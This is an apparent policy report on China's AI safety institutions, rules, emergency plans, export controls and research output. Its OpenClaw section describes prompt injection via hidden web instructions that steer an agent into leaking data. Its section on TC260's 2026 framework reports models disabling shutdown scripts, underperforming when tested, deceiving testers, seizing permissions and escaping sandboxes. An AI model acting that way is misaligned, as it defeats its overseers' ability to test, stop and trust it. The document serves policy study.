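In August 2024 Sheehan reported rumours that leading figures in Chinese AI were asking for a national AI safety institute like those of Britain and the United States, which mainly test frontier models. He expected it to be difficult to set up, because several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI and would have to agree to any new body.

Six months later, at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founding members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several state-backed laboratories. Yao gave a keynote at the launch. According to Concordia AI, Fu Ying linked the association to concern about today's applications and "future AI risks" at another event in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How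 Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credit experts with creating the association and call its emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

The association's official standing was unclear until July, when Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official. It is unclear from Huo's remark whether the support includes money, and Concordia AI's account of the event gives no budget or staff figures. The association is a coalition of existing institutions and doesn't appear to have authority over any company.

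Huo was speaking at the association's first big public event, a three-hour session at the 2025 World AI Conference. It was the first time the conference had given one of its main sessions to safety. At the session, CAICT published an updated set of voluntary safety commitments, and five new companies joined the original seventeen. The companies promised to assess the risk of people abusing AI in "high-risk scenarios" and to take part in international safety discussions, but the text doesn't define the frontier risks they are supposed to prevent. It also drops an earlier mention of AI agents and robots.

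Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle abroad. The organisation now exists, but CnAISDA has so far continued to operate. On 18 July 2026, the day after Xi's speech, it ran a private evening discussion in Shanghai on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

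The experts who wanted a Chinese safety institute therefore got about half of it. They have a name to use at international summits and the planning agency's approval. ChinaTalk's contributor, writing in spring 2025, thought the association was mostly a talking shop for dealing with foreigners, and its known activities since then are mainly meetings. An institute with the power to test models before release would have taken work away from CAICT and the CAC, which may be one reason nobody has created it. Another may be that the leadership saw less need for testing than for a representative at the Paris summit.

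### The "public good" case

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it's hard to keep anyone from using it. A lighthouse is the textbook example, and a published method for testing whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon is also a pretty good one.

At the World AI Conference in July 2024, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers released the report "AI Safety as Global Public Goods", with Xue Lan as lead author. They argued that governments should pay for the products of safety research, such as risk assessment tools, and share them through international networks. Nine months later Xi called AI an "international public good" in remarks to the Politburo. The phrase also appears in several other texts written after the report, some before Xi's remarks and some after.

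| Date | Speaker or text | Phrase | What is the public good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Report led by Xue Lan | Global public goods | Safety research and its tools |
| 2024 | Venice statement of the International Dialogues | Global public good | AI safety |
| April 2025 | Xi, study session | International public good | AI itself |
| July 2025 | Li Qiang, World AI Conference | International public good | AI itself |
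| July 2025 | New AI governance centre in Shanghai | International public goods | The centre's own output |
| July 2026 | Sun Xiaobo, foreign ministry | International public goods | What China provides to other countries |
| July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference | International public goods | What China provides to other countries |

Scott Singer wrote in DigiChina's forum on the study session that Xi had borrowed the language directly from international statements such as the one from Venice. The dates fit, and Xue was well placed to carry the idea from a scientists' statement into a speech by Xi. He led the report, belonged to the group behind the Venice statement, and had lectured to the Politburo three times. Co-authors who work closely with him also used the phrase in a paper published by Oxford University.

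ChinaTalk's contributor found the influence plausible but saw two important differences. Xue and his colleagues meant that everyone gains when someone makes AI safer, while Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a paragraph on helping poorer countries develop it. A government could therefore agree with Xi's sentence without spending anything on safety.

The other difference is between "international" (国际) and "global" (全球). The contributor suggests that a global good belongs to the whole world, whereas an international one passes between countries, and a country can offer it to its friends first. Xinhua's English report translated Xi's phrase as "global", and Singer quoted that translation, so part of the match that impressed him exists only in English.

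In May 2020 Xi promised that a Chinese Covid vaccine would be a "global public good" (全球公共产品), so his speechwriters could have used "global" for AI too. They may have chosen "international" deliberately, or they may treat the two words as synonyms.

But the vaccine promise also points to a more damaging objection, that the phrase is old. Chinese officials had called the Belt and Road programme an international public good for years before anyone applied the phrase to AI. In DigiChina's forum, Kevin Neville likewise placed Xi's phrase within China's broader diplomacy. A speechwriter looking for a line about AI for poorer countries could have taken it from almost any recent speech on development.

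Later uses of the phrase support the diplomatic explanation. The new AI governance centre in Shanghai intends to deliver "a broad range of international public goods", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). In July 2026 Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the foreign ministry, told reporters that China provides such goods and helps developing countries build up their AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). Ten days later Xi said that China "has remained committed to providing international public goods relating to AI", in the ministry's summary. All three statements present China as a donor. If Xi's staff had taken the phrase from safety researchers, at least one of these speakers would probably have applied it to safety.

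"Deep synthesis" is a stronger case because Tencent's term was new, meant much the same in the company's report and in the regulation, and replaced a word that officials were already using. "Public good" was not a new term, and its meaning did not stay the same. The 2021 sentence about human control is better evidence than "public good" because it was more distinctive and meant the same thing when Xi used it, but the idea was common enough abroad that his drafters could have found it elsewhere.

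Finding the earliest official use of the phrase would help settle whether it came from Xue's report. If a Chinese diplomat called AI an international public good before July 2024, the report could not have been the source. An internal paper in which Xue or a colleague recommended the phrase to Xi's office would be strong evidence that the report was the source, as would a draft of the April speech that used the phrase to refer to safety. Neither document is likely to become public soon.

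Looking for the idea may be more useful than looking for the label. In July 2025 the World AI Conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that calls for shared safety-testing platforms whose results different countries would accept. Xue and his co-authors had asked for something close to this a year earlier, and the similarity holds however 国际 is translated. The plan did not come directly from the central government, though, and Concordia AI could not identify a government body responsible for carrying it out.

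### Persuasion or selection

Experts may persuade leaders, or leaders may pick experts who already agree with them. ChinaTalk's contributor seems to believe both. Both can be true, but if leaders pick experts who agree with them, the similarity between their views is much weaker evidence of persuasion, because they would sound alike anyway.

If experts persuade leaders, their ideas should appear in expert writing before official texts, and their advice should sometimes succeed even when it requires leaders to give up something they want. If leaders select experts, invitations should follow the leaders' interests, advice that requires such sacrifices should have no effect, and the experts' emphasis should change after a major speech.

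The fact that experts said something first is weaker evidence of their influence than it seems. The sentence on human control appeared first in an expert document, but Chinese experts produce so much advice that a speechwriter who already knows what Xi wants to say can nearly always find a professor who has said it. Leaders and experts may also be reacting to the same events. Yao's warnings grew more urgent in 2023, the year of Zhang Jun's blunt speech to the Security Council, and ChatGPT alone could explain both.

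The fate of advice that would demand sacrifices is more telling, and selection explains it somewhat better. Zhou Hui's proposed power to halt AI development has not gone beyond an essay, the national AI law has been delayed, and the safety institute became an association without known powers. The delivery workers' clause, by contrast, imposed real costs on large companies. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. But the clause demanded very little of the leadership, which was already disciplining those companies.

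Experts also adjust their advice to suit their readers. In 2025 a scholar at Tongji University argued that officials should classify existential risks from AI under national security, the category the party favours most. Zhou presents regulation as a way for China to gain influence over global rules. This is sensible advocacy, but it makes it harder to tell when experts have persuaded the leaders, because ideas expressed in the leaders' own vocabulary look as if the leaders thought of them first.

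There is some evidence that experts follow the leadership's cues on AI safety. As far as Concordia AI knows, Zheng Nanning had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before he briefed the Politburo. Three months after the briefing, he warned the World AI Conference that AI systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control. He may have given the Politburo the same warning in April, in which case he was leading and the public heard it later. Or he may have decided it was a good time to talk about AI's risks because Xi had called them unprecedented.

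Xue Lan has both given expert advice and publicly explained the leadership's views. He helped write the phrase "always under human control" in 2021. The day after Xi's Shanghai speech, he appeared on state television to explain the speech and praised its historical and global perspective, in remarks that Fudan University reproduced. Experts probably give public praise of this kind partly in return for private access, and we can't infer from it who came up with the ideas in the speech.

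CAICT's next ranking of AI risks would be a fairer test of whether its researchers form their own judgments. In 2025 they made loss of control a medium-low priority because they thought it unlikely to happen soon. If they move it up after Xi's speech, they should be able to point to new test results. Citing the speech instead would mean they were taking their estimate of the danger from the person they are supposed to advise.

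## Which risks Chinese laws, standards and emergency plans address

China's binding AI rules mostly cover political content and ordinary harms. Officials have written about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control mainly in plans, guides and standards that companies are not legally required to follow. The table shows the situation in early December 2026, with risks grouped into four families: (1) political content and social stability, (2) ordinary harms, (3) misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, and (4) loss of control.

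| Instrument | Force | Families of risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | Binding | 1 and 2 | In force since August 2023 |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI | Recommended, but needed for registration | 1 and 2 | In effect since November 2025 |
| Labelling rules for AI-made content | Binding | 1 and 2 | In force; penalties in 2026 |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | 3, in general terms | Amended October 2025 |
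| AI ethics review measures | Binding, on trial | 1 and 2, perhaps 4 | Issued April 2026 |
| Rules on AI companions and minors | Binding | 2 | In force since July 2026 |
| National Emergency Response Plan | Instructions to officials | None named | Revised February 2025 |
| Emergency guidelines for generative AI | Recommended | Several, including 3 | Final version September 2025 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Recommended | Mainly 2, 3 and 4 | Third version September 2026 |
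| Standards for AI agents | Planned | 2 and 3, some 4 | Eight proposed in spring 2026 |
| Export controls on AI technology | Planned, with registration under way | 3, and protection of Chinese technology | Draft October 2026 |
| General AI law | Planned | Unknown | Agency promised faster work in November 2026 |

Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had been in no hurry to issue binding rules after the generative AI measures, and had kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates to the framework. The CAC has since issued binding rules on AI companions, but the observation still holds for weapons and loss of control.

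A general AI law could change that, and its prospects have improved. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. By 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, was promising to speed up work on the "AI Law", according to the technology site IT Home (2026). The agency made a similar promise on 3 November about "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

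The agency gave few details. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a machine-written digest of reports by Bloomberg and others, cites an official as saying that the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. It also links planned safety standards to the fear that AI could escape human control, but this link may be the journalists' interpretation. Neither the law nor the standards have a public timetable. Several groups of scholars have covered extreme risks in their own draft laws, but the government is free to leave those risks out of the official law.

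### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI that companies offer to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and register the model with the CAC before launch. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. First, the company needs documents showing that its training data met the rules, that the data labellers followed instructions, and that it has a sound plan for monitoring the service. Then the model has to pass tests for 31 risks.

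The details are in TC260's basic security requirements, a standard that is formally only recommended but that a company must meet to register a chatbot. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least once a month.

Under a version that TC260 released in February 2024, the company, or a tester it hires, draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of those drawn. A third contains questions it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question.

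Eight of the 31 risks come under "core socialist values". They include subverting state power, damaging the country's image and inciting separatism, as well as promoting violence and pornography, which many companies outside China also filter. The other 23 cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers. The 2024 version required at least 50 questions for each of the eight, so at least 400 of the 2,000 questions, or a fifth, had to cover this group.

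Political risks are therefore a minority of the 31 on the exam. They probably matter to the companies out of proportion to their number, since a chatbot that calls Taiwan a country is likely to cause them more trouble than one that insults old people. None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a weapon or about a model escaping control, although questions on promoting terrorism might overlap with weapon-building.

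In the February 2024 version of the standard, TC260 told companies to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI, and mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for these risks, and none of them is among the 31 in the 2025 standard.

Whether a company must register depends on its service's influence on public opinion. That test makes sense for a content regulator but is poorly suited to catching dangerous models. A laboratory could train a system that is very good at designing toxins, use it only in-house, and never need to register it. A model that tried to escape its operators could do so during training, months before the company had a chatbot to register.

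### Labels, companions and ethics committees

The labelling rules require companies to mark AI-made content, which helps against both fraud and political rumours. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC has penalised well-known apps under these rules, including the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI, both owned by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

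The rules on AI companions are the clearest example of a binding measure that addresses ordinary harms. The CAC and four other agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares them with the December 2025 draft. The final rules apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", so a friendly AI maths tutor is exempt.

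The regulators also relaxed a requirement about users in danger. The draft required a member of staff to take over the conversation if a user told a companion app that he was thinking of suicide. The company now has to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is much cheaper for an app with millions of users, but quite possibly worse for users in danger.

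The regulators were stricter about children. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other intimate relationships, a ban that loses them customers. They also need parental consent for users under 14 and must provide separate modes for different age groups. The ban is probably meant to protect children. The party might also dislike virtual girlfriends because it worries about falling birth rates, but if that were the reason, it would probably have banned them for adults too.

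The ethics review measures, which the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the same month, apply earlier in development than the chatbot tests. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase. Reviewers are supposed to consider whether a system is controllable, so in principle a committee could stop a dangerous experiment that the CAC would never see.

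How well this works will depend on standards that CAICT and another state institute are still preparing. The rules usefully bar an outside service centre from carrying out both reviews of the same project. But they let an institution review its own work in the first round, and a committee of colleagues may be reluctant to reject a project.

### Chemicals, hackers and emergency plans

China's most prominent official statement on AI and weapons is a white paper on arms control, which the State Council's information office published on 27 November 2025. In it, the government called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". Dual-use chemicals have industrial uses but can also go into weapons. For instance, an AI model might suggest a new way to make a nerve agent from ingredients that customs officers don't look for.

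Concordia AI thinks the white paper was the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight chemical risks from AI. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention risks from AI. Concordia AI suggests this is because China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and wanted to publicise it. Other Chinese government bodies had already referred to AI risks in biology and nuclear matters, so the omission is weak evidence that Beijing worries only about chemical risks. The white paper did not require AI companies to test for any of these risks.

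Chinese law does address cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025, contains new language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and on security oversight, and it encourages the use of AI to defend networks. The language is general, so a regulator would need more detailed rules before it could tell a developer which tests to run.

The revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 is harder to interpret. In it, the party and the State Council list "artificial intelligence security" incidents among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", together with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. They define these as events that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

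The emergency plan shows that the leadership expects AI to cause emergencies of some kind and wants officials to watch for them. It doesn't show how severe they expect those emergencies to be, because the same list includes earthquakes, which can kill thousands of people, and network data breaches, which usually kill nobody. Officials may have had in mind a rogue AI system, a hacked traffic-control model, or a wave of deepfake scams.

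In September 2025, TC260 completed emergency guidelines for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. The types include AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. TC260 recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time.

The guidelines follow the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Xi had called for early warning and emergency response that April, but TC260 had published its draft the previous December, so his call can't have prompted it.

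### The OpenClaw warnings

In early 2026 Chinese users rushed to install the AI agent OpenClaw. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* recounts the authorities' response, which shows how they deal with a new danger when they have no rule for it.

The industry ministry acted first, publishing a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February about "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of the agent. The warning also cited the agent's continuous operation, its ability to make decisions and use outside resources, and its "blurred trust boundaries", meaning it is unclear whose instructions the agent should obey. These features could lead to unauthorised actions if someone misled the agent, configured it badly or took it over.

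In mid-March CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, issued a broader warning. It described prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page follows them, perhaps sending out its owner's data. It also warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user and delete emails or important business data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster logo, which added that the agent could spread misinformation.

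Most of these warnings concern cyberattacks and leaked data, though the ministry's point about misinformation is closer to social stability. CNCERT's example of the misunderstood instruction is the only one without an attacker, and it comes closest to loss of control. Zhang and colleagues call it a "limited but real instance" of an AI system acting against its user's intentions. It is far less serious than the disasters Xi's advisers have written about, but it is an official warning about something that could happen in an ordinary office.

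People forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times on WeChat, and posts about lobster farming passed a million views on another platform. TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering everything from installing the agent to removing it.

TC260 began its longer-term work at about the same time. On 20 March it announced a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre that evaluates information security. Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, but its six priorities for 2026 are more practical and include agent safety, guardrails, data protection and AI that imitates people.

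TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards. TC260 wants six of them within a year or two, and the first is likely to be a general security framework. Most of the report is about leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But it also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would be useful against a disobedient agent as well as a hijacked one. If regulators enforce a standard that includes those proposals, China would have its first real rule on loss of control, even if the standard didn't use that term.

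### What changed in TC260's framework

Chinese officials write most openly about misuse and loss of control in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer say it is non-binding but could preview technical standards and even regulations. TC260 released it with CNCERT under the guidance of the CAC, the country's main content regulator, so the CAC has approved language on these risks that appears nowhere in its own chatbot tests.

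The first version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024, already covered weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The second, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also introduced a way of grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists this grading among the main changes.

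TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) is much more specific about how a model might misbehave. It says that a model pursuing a goal may obtain system permissions without authorisation, get round safeguards, hide its real abilities, refuse instructions and deceive the people testing it. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop, and of others that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested. In another case, a model trying to improve its test score broke out of its isolated environment and into real outside systems.

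A new passage also covers cyberattacks that no human ordered. An agent given a legitimate task might decide by itself that breaking into a system is the quickest way to finish it. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause large-scale incidents without warning. Such an attack is a loss-of-control risk as much as a misuse risk, since there is no human attacker. The preface goes further and says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

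The framework also helps interpret Xi's July speech, in which he mentioned "inherent and secondary risks" without explaining the terms. TC260 uses the same two Chinese words as categories. It lists models that deceive testers or refuse instructions under inherent risks, and AI escaping human control under secondary risks, along with AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. If Xi's staff used the terms as TC260 does, both include AI that disobeys people.

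The committee in turn drew on Xi's speech. The preface refers to AI's four "questions of the times", almost certainly the ones he opened it with, and the paragraph on loss of control repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response. The principle was already in the 2025 version, so the committee didn't get the idea from Xi. The examples of deception came from industry.

Two other passages show how much anquan can cover. The drafters' list of AI safety risks includes "certain countries" using export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software, which is a complaint about Washington. The drafters also call the development of AI the "first priority" (第一要务), although they want rules for catastrophic risks. The framework describes many risks but places no legal duty on developers to check for them.

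### Open models and the new export controls

Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* says this earns China goodwill, draws attention and investment to start-ups, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and undercuts expensive American rivals. TC260's 2026 framework also lists risks, including that users can remove safeguards and that no developer can repair flaws in every copy.

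By the summer of 2026 this worry had become practical. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), as almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Mythos, a powerful model from the American company Anthropic. In June the United States blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. In July Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing export limits or licences with Chinese companies, possibly for open models too. Researchers who spoke to Shen for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) thought regulation might soon change.

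On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 additions to China's controlled technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and the other 26 restricted. The ministries want to ban exports of the core technology of models trained on "national key sensitive data", and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

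The draft covers running a restricted model on servers abroad but not using it through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A programmer in Berlin could therefore keep sending questions to a model in China, but the Chinese developer might need a licence before her employer could install the same model in its own data centre.

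Registration has started before the final list is out. On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 also became available for download that month. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was letting the flow of models continue while making clear that it could stop it.

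The danger the ministries want to prevent is less clear. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities, which suggests concern about cyberattacks. But the same list includes designs for advanced AI chips and a dozen solar-power technologies, and the solar technologies pose no obvious safety risk. In July Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, couldn't tell whether the talk of restrictions came from worry about misaligned AI or about losing know-how. The draft suggests that the main motive is more likely worry about losing know-how.

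The exemption for online access fits either motive, because a company that runs its own model can keep the technology secret and can also watch for hackers among its users and cut them off. A model on a public website is available in every country at once, so export controls in practice also restrict publishing it. Whatever the ministries intended, they now have a checkpoint for open models, and they could later use it to ask what a model can do.

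Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University, whose paper Concordia AI summarises, don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but warn that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They propose a permanent centre to assess such models and sort them into three tiers by ability and by how far they might spread. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests the government may also adopt some form of "tiered governance" (分级管理).

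### A proposal to test for catastrophe

Zhang and colleagues, who work at universities in China, the United States and Britain, propose the most detailed plan for turning official concern about catastrophe into a binding duty. They compared China's AI rules and emergency guidelines with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and with state laws in California and New York. Then they checked which parts of the foreign rules would fit into the four phases of China's emergency system. They read the documents closely but did not interview regulators or run experiments on models, so they can show that these parts would fit but not that the Chinese government wants them.

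One paper found that Chinese regulators already require assessments before launch and reports when something goes wrong, but have very few measures that would make a catastrophe less likely. Existing rules mainly cover content and ordinary security. The paper focuses more on prevention, which it compares to building codes, than on limiting harm once something goes wrong, which it compares to fire escapes.

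Their remedy is a frontier safety policy, in which a company writes down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if the model has them. For example, the company might decide that if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will not release the model until it has added safeguards that outside testers can't get round. People can agree on such a policy even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

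Zhang and colleagues would add this to the existing registration procedure. A company would first submit a safety policy with its other documents, including at least several thresholds beyond what its current model can do. The model would then be tested for catastrophic risks as well as the 31 existing ones. They suggest companies could use tests from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and report the results. Regulators might let companies set their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe what must happen at each one.

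They want a legal duty because voluntary promises have proved unreliable, in China and elsewhere. They note that in February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its plan. Tests can find only the dangers that somebody thought of, companies may under-report what they find, and the government may make the requirements too rigid. The plan also fits open models badly, because many of its emergency measures, such as restricting access to a dangerous model, depend on the company still controlling the model. Since so many of China's best models are open, China would have to rely almost entirely on testing before release.

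Registration may also come too late. Companies register when they are ready to offer a service to the public, but the risk of losing control may be highest earlier, while engineers are training and testing a model. The proposal calls for testing throughout development, but it would enforce this through registration, at the end. The new ethics committees review projects before they start, so they might be a better place for some of these checks, if they turn out to have the power to enforce their decisions.

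### Censorship and the same machinery

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues against treating any of this as evidence that China and the West mean the same thing by AI safety. In Colville's view, the party's first priority is political control, and official safety standards build that control into the models. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 had helped with the standard that puts core socialist values first.

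The sample test questions that Colville found cover more than Taiwan. They treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power, and some academic research or public art as potential terrorism. He also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and instead praised the government's treatment of ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also praised the government's efforts.

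One question to three models is a small test, but the answers match what a model would learn to say from the sample questions. Colville reached DeepSeek's model through a foreign provider, so the evasion probably came from the model itself, not from a filter on a Chinese website. People who download these models abroad may therefore get the censorship too.

The best reply is consistent with all of this: a state that can make every public chatbot pass 31 tests can add another. Zhang and colleagues make this argument, saying that the existing thresholds show regulators are willing to set standards for what models do. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes the same point in its headline. Few governments have a comparable release gate, and building one from nothing usually takes years of argument with industry.

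Other tests appear to be on the way. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. According to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), the authorities began building a state-led benchmark for large models in July. The concerns Chen mentions, data leaks and made-up answers, are ordinary harms. Chatbots do not yet have to pass either benchmark.

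The reply is right about the legal mechanisms but less so about the tests. An examiner can find out whether a chatbot will criticise the party by asking it questions, but finding out whether an agent will resist a shutdown requires building a realistic environment, giving the agent a job and trying to stop it. TC260 has warned that some models behave differently when they detect a test, which would make even a very large bank of questions useless for measuring resistance to shutdown. The CAC's experience with content gives it the authority to demand such tests, but little of the skill needed to judge them.

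Adding a test for weapons would also leave the political questions in place. Zhou Bowen wants countries to recognise one another's test results, and a foreign regulator could reasonably accept a Chinese finding that a model won't help anyone make nerve gas. It could not accept a general certificate that the model is "safe", because that certificate would depend partly on the model refusing to discuss Uyghur culture. China's partners would need separate results for each risk, but the present procedure produces a single decision on whether the company may launch.

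## Research papers, model tests and surveys on AI risk in China

Chinese researchers published 57 papers on the safety of frontier AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) takes both figures from a July 2026 report by Concordia AI, whose newsletters are the source of much of what foreigners know about the field. The monthly count was nearly 15 in early 2024 and about six in mid-2023.

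Professors can write about AI escaping human control without any official agreeing with them, so the number of papers mostly measures what scientists care about. Who funds the research and what state institutes choose to test are better evidence of the state's interest.

### What the count includes

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) explains how Concordia AI selected the papers behind the earlier figures. Concordia's staff collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and kept those about large models or AI for scientific research. They excluded work on the safety of smaller models, on protecting AI systems from theft and tampering, and on autonomous weapons.

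The comparison over time is rough because the figures for 2023 and 2024 are averages over seven and six months, while 36 and 57 are totals for single months. A single month's total can also be high because researchers tend to finish papers just before conference deadlines, but deadlines alone could hardly explain a rise from 15 to 57.

The number of "key research groups" depends even more on the rule. Concordia AI listed 13 in October 2023 but only 11 in May 2024, even as the number of papers rose, because it had tightened its criteria. To qualify in 2024, a group needed one researcher who was among the last two or three authors (usually the senior ones) on at least three papers. The 2026 report lists 28 groups. If the threshold is still three papers, some of that increase is due to there being four times as many papers, which lets more researchers reach it.

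The 2024 list also includes Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Because of these foreign ties, we can learn little from either group about what Chinese officials want.

Safety papers are a small share of Chinese AI research. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted about 242,000 AI publications worldwide in 2023, 23% of them from China, or roughly 4,700 a month. Fifty-seven papers a month would be a little over 1% of that. The share in 2026 is probably lower, since the total has surely grown, though a broader definition of safety would raise it.

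Alignment was the most common subject of Chinese papers on AI risk in 2024, and few examined what happens inside large models. Some of the tests that Chinese groups built that year covered severe risks. One from Tianjin University covered power-seeking and self-awareness, and one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory had more than 200 questions on topics such as malware and biological and chemical harm. By early 2026, the subjects included agents that deceive people and weaknesses in how agents use tools, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*.

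A paper on alignment isn't necessarily evidence of worry about loss of control. The same methods make a chatbot more pleasant and obedient, which any company wants, and can also make it more orthodox. Another Shanghai test from the same period checked whether models respected Chinese values such as harmony.

Concordia AI is also part of the field it measures. It advises companies and governments, and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference. Concordia AI reported in late 2025 that two of its staff had contributed to a paper on AI deception led by Peking University, so it may well be counting some of its own work. In October 2026 it sent a delegation to San Francisco to brief OpenAI's technical staff, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. These roles give it some reason to present Chinese safety research as active.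 However, it published its 2024 database along with its method, so a sceptic could check each paper.

### Who pays for safety research

Nick Corvino wrote in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". EconoTimes compared his claim with general figures on Chinese philanthropy. Charities and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, and just under 10% of that went to scientific research, but nobody records how much, if any, went to AI safety.

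Foreign funders face legal obstacles. An overseas non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and funds for a temporary project have to pass through the partner's bank account. So a foundation in California can't send a grant directly to three graduates in Beijing who want to study deceptive models.

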